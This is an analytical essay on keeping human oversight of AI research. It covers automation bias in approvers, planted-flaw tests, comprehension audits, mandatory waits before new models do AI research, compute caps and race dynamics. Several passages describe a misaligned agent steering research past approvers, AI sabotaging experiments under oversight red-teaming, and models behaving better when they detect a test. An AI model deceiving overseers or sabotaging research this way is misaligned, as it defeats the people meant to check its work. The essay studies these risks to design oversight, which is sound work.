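Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking "automation bias". It is easier to judge when there is a right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

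Experience helped those radiologists, but it is not dependable protection. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers with an automated aid. In another experiment it describes, manipulated listing prices swayed house valuations by estate agents as much as those by students, but most of the estate agents denied it, while the students admitted it. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence in the Anthropic trial. With 50 participants, however, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

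An AI company's chief scientist is therefore not immune to over-relying on AI, and may be a poor judge of whether they are. A company would learn little by asking approvers how much they relied on AI.

### What a formality does to speed

An approval without judgement takes almost no time. In the research cycle with 90 days of work and a three-day approval, the total falls to 3.9 days once AI does the work a hundred times faster. If the approver then starts signing within ten minutes, the cycle lasts just over 0.9 days. The research goes more than four times as fast with the approval step still in place.

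Careful review takes longer as the amount of work grows. If a research chief needs two hours to read the evidence from one research cycle, reading a hundred times as much with the same care takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. Harder work takes even longer to review. In January, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that AI's largest productivity gains came on complex work, which is also the work that most needs human oversight.

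Pistillo and colleagues think the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers to choose between rubber-stamping it and passing the review to more AI. Reviewers could also let the work wait, but a company in a hurry will not welcome the delay. Rubber-stamping is the easiest of the three to slip into, because nobody has to decide to do it and the published rules stay the same.

Approval without judgment is also hard to spot in the records. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals have a serious flaw. A careful reviewer might refuse 8 of those and approve the other 92 proposals, while a careless one refuses only 1 and approves 99. Both approve nearly everything, but the careless reviewer lets through 9 flawed proposals instead of 2. For the same reason, a forecaster can't tell how much human approvals slow research just by counting them, and would need to know how long the approvers take and what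 they catch.

### Planted flaws

Giving approvers some proposals that they ought to refuse can show what they catch. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. Such tests also keep people alert, because people who rarely find anything become worse at looking. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

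Medical laboratories take a similar test, in which an outside body sends them samples whose contents it knows, but a laboratory that recognises a test sample may handle it with special care. In 1985, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control reported on a test in which they had disguised the samples as ordinary patients' urine. Of the 13 drug-testing laboratories involved, the worst missed 94% of the samples that contained barbiturates. An AI company would likewise have to make its planted proposals look exactly like real ones, and it would have to make sure that an approved one never ran.

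Testing approvers with planted flaws would work well for frequent approvals, such as code changes or requests for computing power, but badly for large training runs, because there are so few of them. To show with 95% confidence that an approver catches at least 90% of serious flaws, a company would need to plant 29 flaws, and the approver would have to catch them all. An approver who caught five out of five might still have a true catch rate of only 55%. A company that starts two large runs a year would have to write far more fake safety cases than real ones, and senior leaders would soon resent reading them.

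Chan and colleagues have proposed a related test called oversight red-teaming, in which a company tells an AI to subvert the company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether the oversight systems detect the subversion. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal emphasises automated oversight and does not test whether the people involved understand anything.

Planted flaws test only whether an approver catches mistakes. In the Anthropic trial, the agent steered the analysts toward one of two acceptable options, so there was no mistake to catch. A misaligned agent could push research in a direction it preferred through a long series of defensible choices and get past an approver who catches every planted flaw.

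### Comprehension audits

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test understanding directly, as the oral defence of a thesis does. People would answer the auditors' questions without help from AI. They would need a deep understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, but only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They would not have to explain a model's behaviour more deeply than the field as a whole can.

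The group passes if every key aspect is understood by at least one member. If it fails, work on that piece and any release that depends on it stop until the group fixes the failure. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its right to authorise releases and has to withdraw the affected ones. The people involved can appeal. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to help somewhat by itself, because a 1996 experiment found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

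The proposal addresses a real gap, which is that an engineer can supervise, correct and approve an agent's output without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". People may also be losing the skill they would need to understand the output. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library were worse at understanding the library, reading code and finding bugs than those who did not use AI.

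But the audits are untested as a safeguard, and the Anthropic trial suggests how people might pass one without judging anything. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately and could give good reasons for them, but most of the analysts were repeating reasons the agent had supplied. An auditor who asked only why they had chosen a method would probably have been satisfied. Better questions would be why a competent colleague might have chosen the other method and what result would have changed the analyst's mind.

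An audit delays research only a little, since it covers only a sample. People spend more time learning what their agents did so that they can pass if the auditors pick them. If they spent little time on this, the audits would probably not be working.

### AI help for the reviewer

If people can't read everything, AI could read it for them and point out what matters. AI is already good at this in some fields. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors compared reviews of unpublished academic papers without knowing who had written them. In the large majority of cases, the editors preferred the AI reviews to those by well-paid experts.

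The approver now has to trust a second AI, which may share the blind spots of the agent that did the work and can also approve without checking. *EAIR* (2026) describes 480 simulated cases in which reviewers from ten AI models received a wrong conclusion from another AI. The researchers varied the conclusion's apparent source among a vice-president, a lawyer, an intern and an unlabelled agent. The outcome depended on whether the reviewer opened the underlying records, not on the apparent source. AI may also be more inclined than people to accept what it is given. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a choice game in which people kept a preselected option about 88% of the time and language models kept it even more often.

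Clymer and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. This rule is sensible for the final judgement, but applying it to every kind of help would rule out some that is useful. If an AI reviewer reports that a safety test used the wrong version of a model, a person can check that in a few minutes without trusting the reviewer. If it reports no problems, the person has to take that on trust. Approvers should therefore use AI mainly to find objections, and give its reassurance much less weight.

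A company can test an AI reviewer on thousands of planted flaws, which avoids the small sample sizes that limit such tests of executives. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest having the agent that does the work either present the strongest case for each option or ask for the person's view before giving its own. The trial did not test either idea. Asking first may not be enough, since the analysts gave up 60% of their stated preferences when the agent disagreed. But it would at least leave a record of the original view, so the company could see how often its people change their minds and in which direction.

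### What a signature is still worth

Even an approval given without judgement identifies someone who has to answer for the decision. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* warns of a "responsibility gap" in science if researchers rely so heavily on agents that no person is clearly responsible for errors. A required signature closes that gap, at least formally. It also records what was approved, when, and on what evidence, which investigators will need if something goes wrong.

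Holding a person responsible for an approval is somewhat unfair when they had no real chance to judge. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that people may have to answer for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. A company could even find it convenient to have such a person to blame. But an executive who knows they will be blamed has a reason to demand more time or better evidence, provided they can refuse to sign without losing their job.

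An approval step that has become a formality also preserves a person's authority to refuse. An approver who has signed a hundred proposals unread can read the next one if an incident or a worried colleague gives them a reason to. If the company had abolished the step, someone would first have to regain the authority to stop the work, perhaps during an emergency.

A signature can make outsiders feel safer than they are. Boards, regulators and customers tend to take it as evidence that a person reached an independent judgement. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that this evidence is becoming less reliable. They advise organisations to identify which decisions need a person's own judgement and to set aside time for it.

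## Mandatory waits before a new model may do AI research

Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to improve later models until a set number of days after training ends. This gives people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Nobody can rush a fixed wait, whereas an executive can sign a safety report minutes after it arrives. The wait slows research whether or not people use the time well.

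### The proposal and the experiment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to limit how fast AI can improve itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would combine this limit with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and broader control over the pace of AI.

The limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could make the period much longer. Amodei thinks a ban on all use of AI to improve AI would make no sense, because AI has been doing this in small ways for years, for example by writing code that filters data. Amodei also thinks models may soon be able to build their own successors without any human intervention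 or understanding, and that no company should allow this. The wait is meant to draw a line somewhere between these extremes.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei calls this an experiment and that the period may grow longer.

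The commitment is narrow. Older models can keep doing research throughout the 14 days, and the new model can work on safety research from the first day. On a literal reading, the wait also does not cover an unfinished version of the model that helps with research before its training ends. The word "aimed" leaves room for judgement, because much of the work inside an AI company, such as fixing the software that runs experiments, helps both safety and capability research.

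### How a wait changes an intelligence explosion

Suppose a company needs W days of research to produce its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. If s is the speed of research compared with today's, a generation takes W/s days, so the first takes W days, the second W/2, the third W/4, and so on. The total never exceeds 2W, however many generations there are. If W is 180 days, any number of generations would fit into 360 days.

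Now add a wait of L days during which nobody works on the next model. Each generation takes L + W/s days, and N generations take

total time = N × L + 2W × (1 − 1/2^N)

The second term still never exceeds 2W, but the first keeps growing, so N generations take at least N × L days.

| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 days | 194 days | 240 days |
| Third | 45 days | 59 days | 105 days |
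| Sixth | 6 days | 20 days | 66 days |
| All six together | 354 days | 438 days | 714 days |

The wait hardly matters in the first generation but takes up most of the sixth, an effect Amdahl's law describes for any step that doesn't speed up when the others do.

A short wait would still allow enormous progress. Once the research itself takes almost no time, a 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year. If each generation doubled the speed of research, 26 generations would make it about 67 million times faster. A 60-day wait allows six generations and a 64-fold gain, and a 90-day wait allows four generations and a 16-fold gain. The doubling would surely stop long before research became 67 million times faster, but a 14-day wait would do little to restrain such rapid progress.

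The calculation assumes that every generation needs the same amount of research, although improvements may get harder to find. If each generation needed twice as much research as the one before, the AI's added speed would only offset the added work, and every generation would take 180 days. There would be no explosion to prevent, and a 60-day wait would lengthen each generation by a third. The calculation also ignores other fixed delays, such as training time, which would make the wait a smaller part of each generation.

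Another assumption is that the gain per generation stays the same. A company that has to wait might put more improvements into each model. Making research about a thousand times faster takes ten generations if each doubles the speed of research, but only five if each quadruples it. With 60-day waits, that reduces the minimum waiting time from 600 days to 300. Companies would have good reason to do this, since they could keep collecting better algorithms and data during the wait and use them all in the next model.

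### What the old model can do in the meantime

Research can continue during the wait, because the model already doing it can carry on. Neither Amodei's proposal nor Anthropic's experiment requires work to stop, so the assumption that it does is the least realistic one.

Suppose research goes twice as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a 60-day wait, the old model does what the new one would have done in 30 days, so the company loses 30 days rather than 60. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, the company loses five and a half days. In general, when research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old, the loss is

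lost time = L × (1 − 1/g)

The rule also holds for small improvements, because more of them are needed. Research speed doubles after about seven improvements of 10%, and losing five and a half days on each adds up to roughly 40 days.

The minimum of N × L days no longer applies once the old model can produce a successor in less than L days, because the company can then train several new models during a single wait. Each new model would still have to wait L days before doing research, so the wait limits how quickly improvements feed back into research more than how many models the company can train.

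### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has estimated these delays with a more detailed model. It simulates how AI speeds up research and how the resulting better AI speeds it up further. The group runs the model with many possible values for the uncertain quantities and reports the median delay.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much a mandatory wait would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. If a company kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5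 to 5 months. Lifland assumed that this longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, assumptions that favor the policy.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They say the effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued in September that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time.

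The group expects far more from limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping this spending at 15% of a company's total computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
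| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
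| 15% cap on computing for capability research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

### Why the effects differ so much

Postponing a pretraining run for six weeks, as Anthropic did in November, is a one-time delay that doesn't stop other research. Researchers can keep running experiments in the meantime and use what they find in the postponed run. Lifland thinks the model underestimates this delay, but only slightly.

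Every new model has to wait, so the delay accumulates. Each model that starts work late delays the next one, which then has its own wait. This is why the 14-day wait delays the first milestone by about two weeks and superintelligence by 37 days.

A cap on computing slows research every day, and no older model can fill the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that shows the difference:

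software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI agents. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing for capability research. If a cap cut that to 15% and labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about half its former speed under the formula. If labour fell in the same proportion, progress would fall to less than a quarter of its former speed. The true figure would probably be between the two, because AI agents need chips and human researchers don't. By comparison, having to use an older model that makes labour 10% less productive slows progress by about 6%, and only until the wait ends.

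An earlier study, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), also gives computing a central role. In its model, if the growth of computing power halves, so does the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is what waits and caps are supposed to slow.

The gap between two weeks and a year also reflects how severe the measures are, so it does not show that caps work 26 times as well as waits. A company that agreed to the cap in Larsen and Dean's example would give up three quarters of its computing for capability research, while one that adopted the 14-day wait would go without its newest model for two weeks.

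### How far to trust the numbers

Lifland calls the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain, with wide distributions around the medians. Lifland's figures agree with those of Gould and Bostock, but this adds little confidence because both sets of figures rely on the same model.

That model had just produced a large forecasting error. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the version of the model with the fastest forecasts had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

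The forecasters now expect full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, but their methods give different dates. When they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure, the median is February 2027. Extending recent trends in the quality of AI's research judgement gives July or September, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. A wait that began in January 2027 might therefore have one month to take effect before the first milestone, or well over a year.

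Tadepalli also disputes METR's guess that about 80% of Anthropic's speedup came from AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing for experiments, and that counting the extra computing separately brings AI's share below half. If so, holding back the newest model would slow research less than the estimates suggest, and limiting computing would slow it more.

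The ranking of the measures seems more reliable than the estimated number of days. It would be surprising if one postponed run mattered more than a wait repeated for every model, or if a two-week wait mattered more than a two-month one.

### Waits, older models and caps

Some proposals would allow only older models to do AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested limiting companies to models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That amounts to a waiting period about three times as long as the longest that Amodei proposed as a starting point.

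Lifland and colleagues point out that the extra length also delays the moment when the AI doing the research is capable enough to sabotage it, or to shape the next model to serve its own aims. A cap does not do this directly, because a company under a cap can still let its newest and least understood model run all of the remaining research.

Unlike a cap, a long wait also becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. A nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one when models improve slowly, but far behind when they improve quickly. The wait therefore restricts a company most during an intelligence explosion.

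In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a forum post, Lifland and Romeo Dean judge compute caps about as good as mandatory waits, or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more long-term benefits. They think the two are close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible. They also describe a freeze, under which no model above a chosen level of ability may do AI research, however old it is.

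*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* proposes a variant with no fixed wait, in which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton, who wrote it, admits that this would not slow progress enough, but argues that it would show outsiders what the companies can do, and would not hurt the companies' revenue. It would also give any law on releases much more force. If the government had to approve each release, as the MONITOR Act proposes, a company could no longer use an unapproved model to build the next one. But a company could shorten the wait by releasing its model sooner, perhaps before it had finished testing.

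How companies use the computing they free up also matters. Larsen and Dean would shift it to customers and safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study where extra computing for safety should come from. In the model, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not. In one case, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving computing from customers to safety research early cuts that to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also slowed capability research.

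Gan's result suggests that safety research might provide most of the benefit without any delay, depending on how far computing alone can advance safety. If safety research is limited mainly by how fast people can understand new models, extra time would help more than extra chips. Anthropic's wait offers a little of both, because its best model can spend 14 days on safety research while barred from capability research.

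### Checking that a company waits

Outsiders can't easily tell which model did a piece of research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule about internal use requires outsiders to verify how a company uses its computing power. Otherwise, the company could run the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

On the website for their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how such verification might work. A company would record every job on its chips, classify each by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it had classified as something else, and an outside auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat.

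Dean and Larsen count computing as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, whatever its purpose, while Anthropic's wait depends on what the research is "aimed" at. An auditor would find the effects test easier to apply, because a company can always describe a different aim. But a strict version of the effects test would also bar a new model from a lot of useful safety work, and Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

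The starting date also needs a precise definition. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that the company send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, the numbers that training produces. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The minimum wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents, take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

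The company could keep training the model during the wait. If the rule also stopped training, the company would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and would save up improvements to use all at once later. The resulting larger gain per generation could offset the wait.

### Is 14 days too short?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's experiment is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days before a likely catastrophe.

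Häggström chose these assumptions to favour Anthropic. Six generations may be far too many, and Häggström also assumes that research stops during each wait and that no improvements accumulate for later. Gould and Bostock use a model in which research continues and estimate 37 days, less than half of Häggström's figure.

Häggström also believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do, and that Anthropic could stop building such systems altogether. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so great. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the 14 days and the longer period Amodei recommends as a sign of the pressure on AI companies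 to keep up.

Lifland views the experiment more favourably. He calls its effect "non-negligible" and considers it good practice as well. Anthropic will have to find out which tasks count as capability research, how to keep agents from using the new model for them, and how much slower its teams work without it. A company that has solved these problems for a 14-day wait could fairly easily extend it to 60 days, and lawmakers could copy a rule that had already worked somewhere.

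Practice is a good reason to start with a short wait, but not a reason to keep it short. Lifland doesn't claim it is, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Häggström is right that 14 days would add very little safety by itself. The experiment would be more useful if Anthropic published what it learned and said in advance what would make it lengthen the wait.

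### When the wait ends without a decision

A waiting period does not by itself require human approval. Anthropic's published commitment, for example, only bars certain uses of a new model for 14 days. Unless something else prevents it, the company can begin those uses on the fifteenth day even if nobody has examined or approved the model.

A mandatory wait withstands some pressures that weaken sign-offs. A 14-day wait lasts 14 days even if someone signs off carelessly or an AI does the review. People who review a model during the wait also have less reason to rush, because the company gains nothing if they finish early. The company can still abolish the wait, but someone has to decide to do so.

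A wait is weaker than a sign-off when the reviewers find something wrong, because it does not give them the authority to keep the model out of research for longer. Amodei's proposed law would separately provide some of that authority. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk.

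OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a limit based on evidence instead of time. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, they called for a ceiling on AI's abilities relative to people's, 凤凰网 reports. A developer whose model crossed certain thresholds would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough before going further. Such a rule could hold back a dangerous model indefinitely, or cause almost no delay if the developer produced the proof quickly and whoever judged it was easily satisfied.

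A company could set a minimum wait and also require a named person's approval at the end of it. The approval would often add no delay, because a three-day review fits inside a 14-day wait. If the review took 20 days, only the approval requirement would keep the model out of research for the last six days.

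## Whether competition would remove approval steps

A company that waits for a person's approval loses ground only to rivals that do not. Many observers argue that once AI does everything else, a company that still waits will fall behind, and its managers will drop the approval step to catch up. How strong this pressure gets depends on what else slows the research down.

### The price of an approval relative to a rival

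Take two companies that are alike except that only one requires a person's approval. AI does W days of work s times faster than people did, other fixed delays take F days, and the approval takes L days. The company without the approval is then faster by a factor of

1 + L / (W/s + F)

The table applies this to the cycle with 90 days of work and three days of approval. It also shows how long the rival would take to close a 90-day gap, measured at the careful company's pace.

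| AI speed | Rival's advantage, no other delay | Time to catch up | Rival's advantage with 30 days of training | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 3% | 7.4 years | 2.5% | 9.9 years |
| 10 times faster | 33% | 9 months | 8% | 3.2 years |
| 100 times faster | 4.3 times as fast | 27 days | 10% | 2.5 years |

At today's speeds, a three-day approval puts a company only slightly behind its rivals. If AI worked a hundred times faster and nothing else held up the research, the same approval, repeated each research cycle, would use up a three-month lead in under a month. But if each cycle still included a month of training, the lead would last two and a half years. The competitive pressure to remove approvals of large training runs depends at least as much on how long the runs take as on how good AI becomes at research.

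Competition puts pressure on small approval steps first. An approval that delays an hour-long experiment belongs in the left half of the table, and an approval for a month-long training run belongs in the right half.

Approval steps hurt competitiveness only by causing delay, and a manager can recover nearly all of that time by abolishing the step, giving it to an AI reviewer, or signing without reading. Signing without reading is the easiest of these, so competition will probably turn many approval steps into formalities before anyone abolishes them.

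### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds; otherwise the AI causes a disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 lowers its score by 0.7 and runs a 30% risk of disaster if it wins.

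Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team also adds ε to its risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

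safety level = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that capability counts for twice as much as safety:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
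|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely here. However, adding teams can make one less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

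In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, a result that surprised the people who built it. When every team's capabilities are known to all, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e. It therefore takes every precaution when its lead is large but almost none when the race is close. AI companies know a good deal about each other's capabilities from public tests and releases, so they are probably closer to the right-hand column than to the left. This is a reason to be careful about what companies disclose. A government can ask companies who approves their training runs without also telling every company how far behind its rivals are.

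In the model, a high μ means that a team gains little by skipping precautions such as approval steps, as when a month of training takes up most of the cycle. As approvals become the largest remaining delay, a company gains more by dropping them, which corresponds to a lower μ. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is one in which no team takes precautions.

But the model has a single finish line and includes no setbacks before it, such as a smaller accident that delays a team, customers leaving, or a government stepping in. Most replies to the argument from competition concern things the model leaves out.

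### Selection among companies

The teams in the race model decide to cut safety, but in another version of the argument, safety can fall without anyone choosing this, because careful companies lose out to careless ones.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story in which companies automate until people no longer control the economy. In one version managers automate their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In a third, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. The versions end in much the same way because competition favours whatever is faster. Critch concludes that changing one company or one AI system may not be enough, and suggests reducing the competitive pressure itself. If so, persuading one chief executive to keep a three-day review would achieve little.

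In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They expect that companies with strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps unable to compete, and that people who resist the pressure will be replaced by people who don't. They add that companies stop investing in human skills for a task once they expect AI to take it over. An AI company that expected to automate its approvals in two years would have little reason to train anyone to judge a training run. Its approvals would then get worse, which would strengthen the case for dropping them.

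Pistillo and colleagues expect competitive pressure and better technology to make companies hand over the remaining human tasks in AI research until no person is involved. They think the pressure is greatest if an early lead could become permanent. They quote the companies' own expectation that an advantage could compound into "a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. If so, the catch-up times in the table would be too optimistic, because a company that fell behind might never catch up.

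The prediction that competition would remove approval steps is plausible for small steps, where companies have already given up many approvals. For authorization, it rests mainly on argument, since people still make those decisions. Selection between companies also takes time and needs many competitors. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and they have enough money that none will go bankrupt because its research is 3% slower. Careful companies are therefore more likely to copy careless ones than to disappear. Their managers would drop approvals for fear of falling behind, perhaps long before their companies actually fell behind.

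Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios such as that of Kulveit and colleagues for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out organised opposition and open conflict, which have often changed the course of a technology. Jedlička also cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Approval steps could disappear in the same way if each company wrongly believed that the others had already dropped theirs. But widespread alarm about AI could also produce the opposition that the scenarios omit.

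### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, thinks this may make the problem look harder than it is. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other side does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the other side is going slowly, racing ahead raises the chance that everyone dies, including you, from 10% to 50%. You might well prefer to go slowly too. The game is then closer to a "stag hunt", in which each hunter will gladly hunt a stag if the others do, but would rather catch a hare than hunt the stag alone.

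Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much each side dreads the other's victory. If extinction has a value of 0, a side's own victory 1 and its rival's victory v, assume that surviving after both go slowly is worth the average of the two victories. With Carlsmith's risks, going slowly with a slow rival is then worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 and racing ahead of it is worth 0.5, so going slowly is better whenever v is above about 0.11. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if each side sees the other's victory as almost as bad as extinction.

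Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the US can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, that puts v close to zero. It is harder to believe that an American company feels this way about another American company.

A stag hunt still goes badly if the players don't trust each other. If v is 0.5 and each side is equally likely to win when both race, going slowly is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is at least 46% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that assuming the worst can bring it about, and that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless. So the companies need good evidence about each other, but they may not need heavy penalties.

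### How much delay a lead can pay for

A company that is well ahead can stop for approvals and stay ahead. Parrack (2026) makes this case for the US as a whole in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay published by Forethought. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research does not divide perfectly among more machines, Parrack puts the resulting advantage in research speed at about 1.9 times when the two have equally capable AI.

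A company that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival can spend 47% of the rival's cycle waiting for approvals and still finish at the same time. At today's pace of research, that would leave time for many approvals. If the rival's cycle takes 90 days, the company can wait 43 days. If AI shortens the rival's cycle to nine days, the company can wait 4.3 days, still enough for a three-day approval. If the cycle shrinks to 0.9 days, it can wait about ten hours. The same speed advantage therefore leaves less time for approvals as research accelerates, unless training or some other delay keeps the cycles long.

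Parrack also argues that the US would have an advantage regardless of research speed. If China spent half its computing power on research, the US could match that amount and still have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else, including defence. So even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run many more of them.

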